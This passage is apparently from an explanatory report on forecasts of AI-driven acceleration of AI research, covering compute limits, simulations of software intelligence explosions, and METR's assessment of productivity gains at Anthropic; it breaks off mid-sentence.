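Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment fully part of the loop. A hypothetical planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. More compute automates more tasks, which raises output and allows more investment. Because the planner foresees the benefits of automation, investment rises long before AI produces much, and it eventually exceeds 10% of world GDP.

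Some of the results are implausible as forecasts. Under *GATE*'s default settings, 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, immediately goes to AI. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best level of investment for 2025 is $25 trillion. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* critically discusses GATE's default scenario, including its projection that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027.

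These figures are large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and the model assumes that AI can eventually do every task as well as they do, without robots or other special equipment. A planner who knows this for certain should invest enormous sums. Real investors lack that certainty, and competitors would capture some of the benefits of their research. *GATE* has optional settings that account for both problems, and using them reduces investment in the model. Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a qualitative description of how the loops behave.

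### What limits the growth of compute

The supply of compute is still growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. These sales add to the total stock, which had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow to the same rate. Sales growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that this trend is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

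Growth in AI computing power can be uneven. Shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is about an eighth of the world's stock in January, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts at just over 15 million.

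#### Factories, memory and power

Chip factories take years to build, so in the short run extra money mostly buys a larger share of existing production. AI chips also need fast memory, nearly all of which comes from three companies, and a memory shortage delays the whole server. When supply can't keep up, prices rise, and the same investment buys less compute. This is already happening to some extent. TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, but according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), part of the increase reflects higher equipment costs.

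Power could become a tighter limit. The chips in use in January needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year and chips became no more efficient, it would need over 150 gigawatts after three years. More efficient chips will reduce that figure, but efficiency would have to rise 2.5-fold every year to keep power use constant.

#### Opposition to data centres

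Companies also need data centres to house the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is less than a tenth of what the nine cloud companies are spending in 2026 alone, and some projects may move elsewhere. So far the opposition has raised costs and caused delays but hasn't stopped the expansion. Political limits on releasing models could matter as much as limits on building, because a company that can't sell a model earns no revenue from it to pay for the next one.

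#### Running out of GDP

Even if companies solve all these problems, spending on compute can't grow faster than the economy forever. The nine companies' capital spending in 2026 is a little under 1% of world output, though not all of it goes to AI. If this spending grew by 60% a year while the world economy grew by 3%, it would reach a tenth of world output in five to six years and exceed all of it about five years later. Investors would have to slow that growth well before then.

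Most of the recent growth in compute depends on this kind of spending. Cloud companies' budgets have roughly doubled in a year, while the computing power sold grows about 2.5-fold, so computation per dollar improves by only about 20%. If spending grew no faster than the economy and computation per dollar doubled every three years, as is initially the case in Davidson's 2023 model, compute purchases would grow by only about 30% a year.

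AI could postpone this slowdown by making the economy grow faster or by speeding up chip research. But for spending to keep growing by 60% a year without taking a larger share of output, the world economy would also have to grow by 60% a year, the top of the range in *GATE*.

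## How fast and how far progress could run

A feedback loop through factories and power stations takes years to complete, but a software loop could accelerate within months if the conditions for it hold. In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden built a simulation to estimate how fast this acceleration would be and how much progress it would bring before it stopped. The results depend on four inputs, each supported by little evidence.

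### Inside the simulation

The simulation begins when a company fully automates its AI research. Davidson and Houlden take this to mean that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. From then on, the company adds no chips, and nobody stops the work to check that it is safe or legal.

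Progress then consists of repeated doublings of software. After each one, the next doubling time is

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p, the response to parallel labour, is λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research effort. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the limit of what software can achieve.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

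| Input | Low | Median | High | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× | Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Efficiency records from computer vision, with adjustments |
| Response to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for labour's weight |
| Distance to the limits, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning |

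The estimate of the initial speed-up rests partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly, they expected full automation to speed up AI progress about fivefold, with answers ranging from 2 to 20. Davidson and Houlden assume that software provides half of all progress, so a fivefold speed-up overall means a tenfold speed-up in software. When asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the researchers gave higher figures that imply a 28-fold speed-up in software.

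In the economic model, the pace of progress rises 15-fold, the product of two effects. Having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for experiments. Having researchers think 30 times as fast causes no duplication, so it raises the pace 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eightfold, lower than most of the estimates, including the model's 15-fold, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made many of the easy improvements.

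They started from the estimate of r for computer vision, 1.4. They raised it to 4 to include better capabilities and post-training, then lowered it to 1.2 to allow for fixed hardware and the approaching limits. The bounds are simply a third of that value and three times it (0.4 and 3.6). About 58% of this range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they used, which gives their "roughly 60%" chance of acceleration.

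### A run with the median inputs

Before automation, software doubles every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 11 days. Eleven years of overall progress correspond to 88 doublings, because software doubled four times a year and provided only half of the progress. With all four inputs at their medians, the formula gives these times:

| Doubling | r at the start | Time taken |
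|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 16th | 1.00 | 9 days |
| 31st | 0.79 | 12 days |
| 41st | 0.65 | 27 days |
| 51st | 0.52 | Almost 4 months |

The pace peaks after about five months, at only a third above its starting level. The company completes about 35 doublings in the first year, equal to a little over four years of overall progress at the old rate. If every doubling had taken 11 days, it would have completed 32. In the median case, therefore, nearly all of the compression comes from the initial speed-up rather than the later acceleration.

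Across all the simulations, the probabilities were:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These figures assume that full automation has already happened. Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Davidson and Houlden also cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress would turn 30,000 expert-level systems thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million far more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

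Davidson and Houlden doubt that 30 years of progress could fit into one year. That would take either an efficiency gain of 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or, more likely in their view, a new kind of AI that improved greatly without more effective compute. The simulation doesn't test this doubt, because it always sets the limit at 16 years of progress or less. In 40% of the runs the limit is below ten years, so those runs can't reach ten years of progress whatever their other inputs are.

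### How far software could improve

To estimate how far progress could run, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. The brain performs about 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning, by one estimate. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28, or 10,000 times as many. Because both figures are uncertain, they allow for a gap of anywhere from 100 to 1 million times.

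Human learning isn't the limit either. They list several ways in which an artificial system could improve on it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the network | 10–100,000× |
| Training only on relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the traits behind differences in human intelligence | 3–10× |
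| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10× |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top figure was extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude equals about a year of progress at that rate.

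The largest entry in the table comes from applying the Chinchilla rule of about 20 pieces of data per parameter to the brain. The brain has around 10^14 synapses. At one piece of data per second, it takes in about 10^9 pieces in 30 years, roughly two million times fewer than the rule requires. A smaller network with more data might then match the brain with about 30,000 times less computation. But the rule describes Transformers, and the rate of one piece per second is arbitrary. At a thousand pieces per second, the brain would have about 2,000 times too little data.

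Multiplying the separate gains can also overstate the total. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests on language models, the combined gain was less than half of what the separate gains implied. Even the lowest estimate of the remaining room for improvement, a millionfold, is far larger than the 700-fold efficiency gain measured since 2019 for GPT-2's level of performance. That gap doesn't rule out a millionfold gain, because researchers have had only a few years to work on these models.

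### The delay from retraining

A better training method produces better automated researchers only after a company has trained a model with it. If each generation takes three months to train, the company gets four generations a year, however quickly its researchers find new methods.

Progress can still accelerate under this constraint if each generation is a larger improvement than the last. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* separates the doubling time from the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the loop takes. Suppose each generation takes three months and capability rises 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 16-fold. The doubling time falls from three months to about six weeks and then to about three weeks. But each generation has to produce twice as many doublings as the one before in the same three months.

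Even if each generation's length shrinks towards zero, growth may not become infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that if the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time still grows without limit.

A company can use better algorithms to shorten training instead of making the next model more capable. Suppose its last run took three months and its researchers have since raised algorithmic efficiency eightfold. On the same chips, it has these options:

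| Length of the next run | Effective compute, compared with the last model | Approximate gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8× | 13.5 points |
| 6.5 weeks | 4× | 9 points |
| 3 weeks | 2× | 4.5 points |
| 11 days | Same | None |

The last column uses the average relationship between training compute and index points. Even the 11-day run is useful, because the company could use the saved chip time for experiments, but it doesn't produce a more capable researcher.

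Davidson and Houlden include this trade-off in a second version of their simulation. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. A pace that would otherwise double after every five doublings of software now doubles after every six. Including retraining barely changes the probability of three years of progress in one year, which goes from 56% to 57%. The probability of ten years of progress in one year rises slightly, from 17% to 19%. This may be because the same rule lets companies lengthen their training runs when progress slows, which makes the slowdown more gradual.

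This version assumes that companies can keep shortening their training runs. Five halvings would reduce three months to less than three days, and nobody has shown that a leading model could be trained and checked that quickly. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would limit progress. A company might avoid some of them by repeatedly improving a finished model through post-training, but it is unclear how much the model could improve this way before the company had to train a new one.

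### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research automates itself very quickly. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the scenario's original calculations. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", and finally improves itself without human help. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

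In the last stage, progress accelerates without more compute if AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case, taste doesn't improve fast enough, and each doubling of AI's uplift to software research takes 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the calculations behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, and doublings speed up at least that much in 17% of the new simulations.

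The AI Futures Project's forecast is less optimistic about acceleration than Davidson and Houlden's because it uses different evidence. Davidson and Houlden start from past gains in efficiency, whereas the AI Futures Project estimates research taste from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. Neither had a long record of AI choosing research directions to draw on, and that is the skill that matters most at this stage.

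However, compute keeps growing in this model, so progress can be fast even as returns fade. With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three years. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because AI might also automate hardware research and production, or choose research that needs fewer experiments.

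*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added to the model the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, which earlier versions had left out. This made the transition somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one, whereas retraining had almost no effect in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Brendan Halstead also adjusted the results to allow for delays that nobody had thought to model, giving each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

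The latest forecasts, from November, predict much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, kept the August model but selected the simulations that matched METR's new estimate of how much AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a pace by then. They all now expect AI that makes human researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

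If both forecasts are right, only months would separate the two milestones. The change rests mainly on one estimate of the current pace, not on new evidence about returns to research or the limits of software. It does show that the earlier model could have greatly underestimated the speed of progress.

### The case for a short explosion

Erdil and Barnett expect much less from automating research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they dispute the popular view that AI will affect the economy mainly by speeding up research. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett also doubt a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. One order of magnitude is just over three doublings, or about a year of growth in effective compute at recent rates.

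A ceiling on research effort could produce such an early end. Suppose a shortage of experiments limits research effort to ten times its human level, however many automated researchers the company runs. With λ = 0.6, this makes discovery about four times as fast. With β = 0.5, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then divides the growth rate by 1.41, so progress returns to its original pace after four doublings, a 16-fold gain. A ceiling of a hundred times the human level would extend this only to eight doublings, a 256-fold gain.

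Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and experiments, which puts no ceiling on research effort. Even a short explosion of progress could matter, because a tenfold gain in efficiency within a few weeks would be far faster than anything so far.

### Why the estimates differ

Chan and colleagues find that the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation. They average earlier estimates for three subfields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

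This speed depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, whereas growth models usually assume a λ of at most one. If r stayed the same but λ were 0.3, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last. The tenfold increase would then take about six years instead of a year and a half.

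Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of software progress and leave out any immediate speed-up from automation. If automation made that progress eight times faster on the first day, their nine doublings would take about two months.

Their calculation also assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else runs short. Nine doublings are about 2.7 orders of magnitude, which is well within what Davidson and Houlden allow but beyond the point where Erdil and Barnett expect the explosion to end. If it ended after one order of magnitude, the pace would have risen only about 2.5-fold.

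So two forecasters can agree that r is above one and still expect very different progress. The initial speed-up mostly determines how much progress happens in the first few months. The response to parallel labour determines how sharply progress accelerates after that, and the room for improvement determines how long it can continue. In the AI Futures Project's model, growth in compute can also keep progress fast after a software loop alone would have faded, but the other calculations hold compute fixed.

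### Guesses, small surveys and the forecasters' reply

Several of these inputs are guesses, and some come from only a few people. The five researchers in the survey gave answers almost three times as high when the question was broken into parts. Another estimate of the initial speed-up, 21-fold, comes from interviews with researchers who had never worked in a fully automated laboratory and who guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%.

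A more detailed model still has this problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters, while its own model has 8. One of the 33 controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it could move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

The forecasters accept much of this criticism. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It defends the model as a way to make those guesses explicit, so that critics can replace them with their own. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group reduced its reliance on time horizons by adding two methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and AI's uplift to programmers. It gives the most weight to the uplift method, partly because that method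 depends less on whether growth is faster than exponential. However, its uplift figures come partly from staff surveys.

Davidson and Houlden call their simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They argue that the broad conclusion is more reliable because it also holds in the version with retraining and in another where AI's contribution grows gradually over five years. The gradual version uses a higher median r (1.7) and a more distant limit (14 years of progress). Its chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%, close to the 56% in the comparison run, but the chance of ten years rises from 17% to 32%.

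The three-year result therefore seems to depend fairly little on r and the limits, but it depends heavily on the initial speed-up. With the other inputs at their medians, a twofold speed-up produces about 1.1 years of overall progress in the first year, while a 32-fold speed-up produces about 6.6. All the versions draw this speed-up from the same range, so their agreement doesn't show whether the range is right.

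## What has been measured inside AI companies

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimate of how much full automation would speed up AI progress was based partly on a survey of five researchers. Since then, AI companies and outside evaluators have tried to measure the effect of AI on real research. Their results range from a 20% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, partly because they use different measures. Some count lines of code, some ask researchers how productive they are, and others track how fast the finished models improve.

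### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most information about AI and its risks has come from AI companies themselves. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

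The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

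The estimate depends on which models the analysis includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone also fit a single jump in capabilities, with Claude Mythos, and improvement at the old rate otherwise. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's best models also solve most of the questions in many benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that skills relevant to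 AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Still, the estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful, because estimates of the returns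 to research (r) depend on them. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

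### Why a weak loop can double the pace

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if growth keeps speeding up while outside inputs stay fixed. Anthropic's staff and compute were both growing during the year METR studied, and under those conditions even a feedback loop that would fade without added inputs can double the pace of progress.

Suppose each 1% gain in effective compute improves the company's automated researchers enough to produce a further 0.5%. That 0.5% then produces another 0.25%, and so on. The total is

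1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

The same growth in staff and compute that used to bring one year of progress now brings two. If that growth stopped, nothing would replace the 1% that starts each series, and progress would slow.

A loop of strength s multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s), where s is the product of the three factors in the condition for acceleration. The table applies this formula to METR's estimates, on the generous assumption that AI caused the whole speed-up.

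| Strength of the loop (s) | Pace while outside inputs keep growing | If outside inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.4 times the old pace | Progress slows |
| 0.47 | 1.9 times | Progress slows |
| 0.64 | 2.8 times | Progress slows |
| 1 | Keeps rising | Growth stays exponential |
| Above 1 | Keeps rising | Growth accelerates |

These values of s hold only if the pace has finished adjusting. If s is above one, the pace also passes through 1.9 times its old level but keeps rising, so a single doubling could come from a loop that levels off or one that keeps accelerating. Later changes in the pace would be more informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year.

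### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If models are improving twice as fast, their researchers must have sped up by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates, based on three assumptions, that researchers now get about ten times as much done. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

#### Algorithms carry the whole increase

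Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Since training compute isn't growing any faster than before, algorithms have to account for all of the extra progress. If they used to provide half of it, they must now improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If they used to provide two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

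Independent figures give similar results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, for overall progress to have doubled in speed, algorithms must now improve about 3.4 times as fast as before if they used to improve threefold a year, or about 2.7 times as fast if they used to improve tenfold. The doubling is the weaker part of the calculation. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times and algorithms used to provide half of progress, they need to improve only 1.8 times as fast.

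#### Labour and experiments matter equally

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their productivity doesn't double the pace of discovery. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, with an elasticity of substitution of one. Research labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

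Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption about experiments | Labour uplift if algorithms improve 2× as fast | Labour uplift if algorithms improve 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| Labour has 55% of the weight | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| Labour has a third of the weight | 8× | 27× |
| Experiment compute rises as much as labour | 2× | 3× |
| Equal weights, but σ = 0.5 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

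In the last row, even unlimited labour can't quite double research effort without more experiments. If AI has doubled or tripled the pace of algorithmic progress through labour alone, the bottleneck must be less severe than that row assumes.

Karthik Tadepalli raises an objection based on the fourth row, where experiment compute rises too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

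Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs triple relative to their old trends, progress also triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

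A software intelligence explosion has to work with a fixed stock of chips, so any speed-up that came from extra experiment compute is no evidence for one. That holds even if the extra compute counts as an effect of AI because the company would have had less reason to buy it otherwise. It is uncertain how large a speed-up the extra compute produced at Anthropic. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway.

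#### Ideas have become harder to find

A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Its human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate from 4–9 to about 10.

Jones's law allows a rough check. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. Efficiency is now about 2.3 (3^0.75) times what it would have been at the old pace. If idea difficulty (β) is 0.25, this extra progress lowers the growth rate by a factor of 1.23. With equal weights, labour has to rise by a factor of about 1.5 (1.23²) to compensate, which raises the required uplift from 6.3 to 9.4, close to Cotra's figure. With a β of 0.5, the required uplift is about 14, or over 30 if the faster pace has also lasted a full year. With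 a speed-up of 1.4 and a β of 0.25, the same check gives an uplift of about 4.

Ten is a reasonable central value, but the calculation could also have produced 4 or 30. Cotra notes that ten agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about twelve, but the wide range makes that agreement less impressive.

A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth far more than ten times the staff, because faster researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched the uplift however many people it hired.

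### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, which would produce better models sooner. If this compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd's separate extrapolation from Anthropic's data on automated work. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

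The result depends on what it takes to double the pace again. Suppose the next doubling would take 12 months at today's pace. The table shows three possibilities for the doublings after that.

| Progress needed for each further doubling of the pace | Next doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
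| Four times as much | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

All three cases fit the one doubling that METR observed, even though the pace becomes infinite within two years in the first case and hardly changes for years at a time in the last.

One conclusion people might draw from the assessment is that full automation of AI research will come sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this is clearly right, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. Many other forecasters were also too cautious. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) gave 8%.

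The other conclusion is that progress will keep accelerating after full automation, and here Davidson changed his mind only moderately. He considers the loop one link at a time:

- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate rise in capabilities brought a large rise in labour, so this link is much stronger than he had thought.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** The pace roughly doubled without a shortage of experiments stopping it, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later, which Davidson always considered more likely. Some algorithms may also need ever larger training runs.
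- **From more research effort to better models.** Some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which turned out to be an unusually productive source of gains. This suggests slightly higher returns than he had assumed.

The evidence for the first link partly trades off against the evidence for the last, because the less of the recent speed-up someone attributes to AI, the more of it must come from research having become more productive for other reasons. Davidson concludes that the outcome "could go either way". He also expects automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress never accelerates after that.

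### Code counts, surveys and trials

Measures of researchers' productivity are much easier to obtain than measures of progress, but most are hard to interpret. The best-known is the amount of code that programmers merge (add to a company's shared software). Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rate was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

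The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google. This could mean that programmers produce twice as much code as before, or that they produce the same amount and type only half of it.

Kwa (2026) tries to estimate how the eightfold increase in code affects research. If each line is as useful as before, every standard economic model he tried implies an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. For example, suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times the code then doubles output. But if half of that code is padding, the useful amount has risen only fourfold and output 1.6-fold. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

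#### Asking researchers

Surveys can cover work that code counts miss. METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI tools had changed their work. The median answers were a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of what they produced. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have considered worth the time. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027.

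There is some reason to doubt such answers. In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, while the survey's respondents remember a gain for March 2025. The two groups did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of an internal staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

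In the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the company's staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between its current position and one in which its technical employees had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. The author considers that very unlikely. Respondents may have been thinking mainly of programming. If programming takes up half of the working day and AI makes it four times as fast, the day's work takes 62.5% as long as before, an overall uplift of only 1.6 times.

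#### Randomised trials

A trial can avoid the problem of self-assessment by assigning some tasks to be done with AI and others without it. METR began a second trial of this kind in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that its results are unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of the people who benefit most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't accurately measure how long each task took.

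METR's newer study design gives every participant AI but varies the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

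This comes closer than a survey to measuring how much a given improvement in capabilities adds to research. But it covers a single task whose result is easy to check, and AI is particularly good at such tasks. It also counts only the participants' own time, not the compute that they and their agents used.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combined figures like these into a rough test of whether progress is already self-sustaining. With their values of 1 for returns to research and 6.5 for the capability response, progress is self-sustaining only if ε(R,C), the response of research effort to capability, exceeds 1/6.5. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. At Anthropic, for example, research would have to have been more than about 15% more productive with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7, which scores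 one point lower.

To see whether recent models have achieved this, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The older model scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped programmers at all. If the uplift has since risen from one to four, each point was worth

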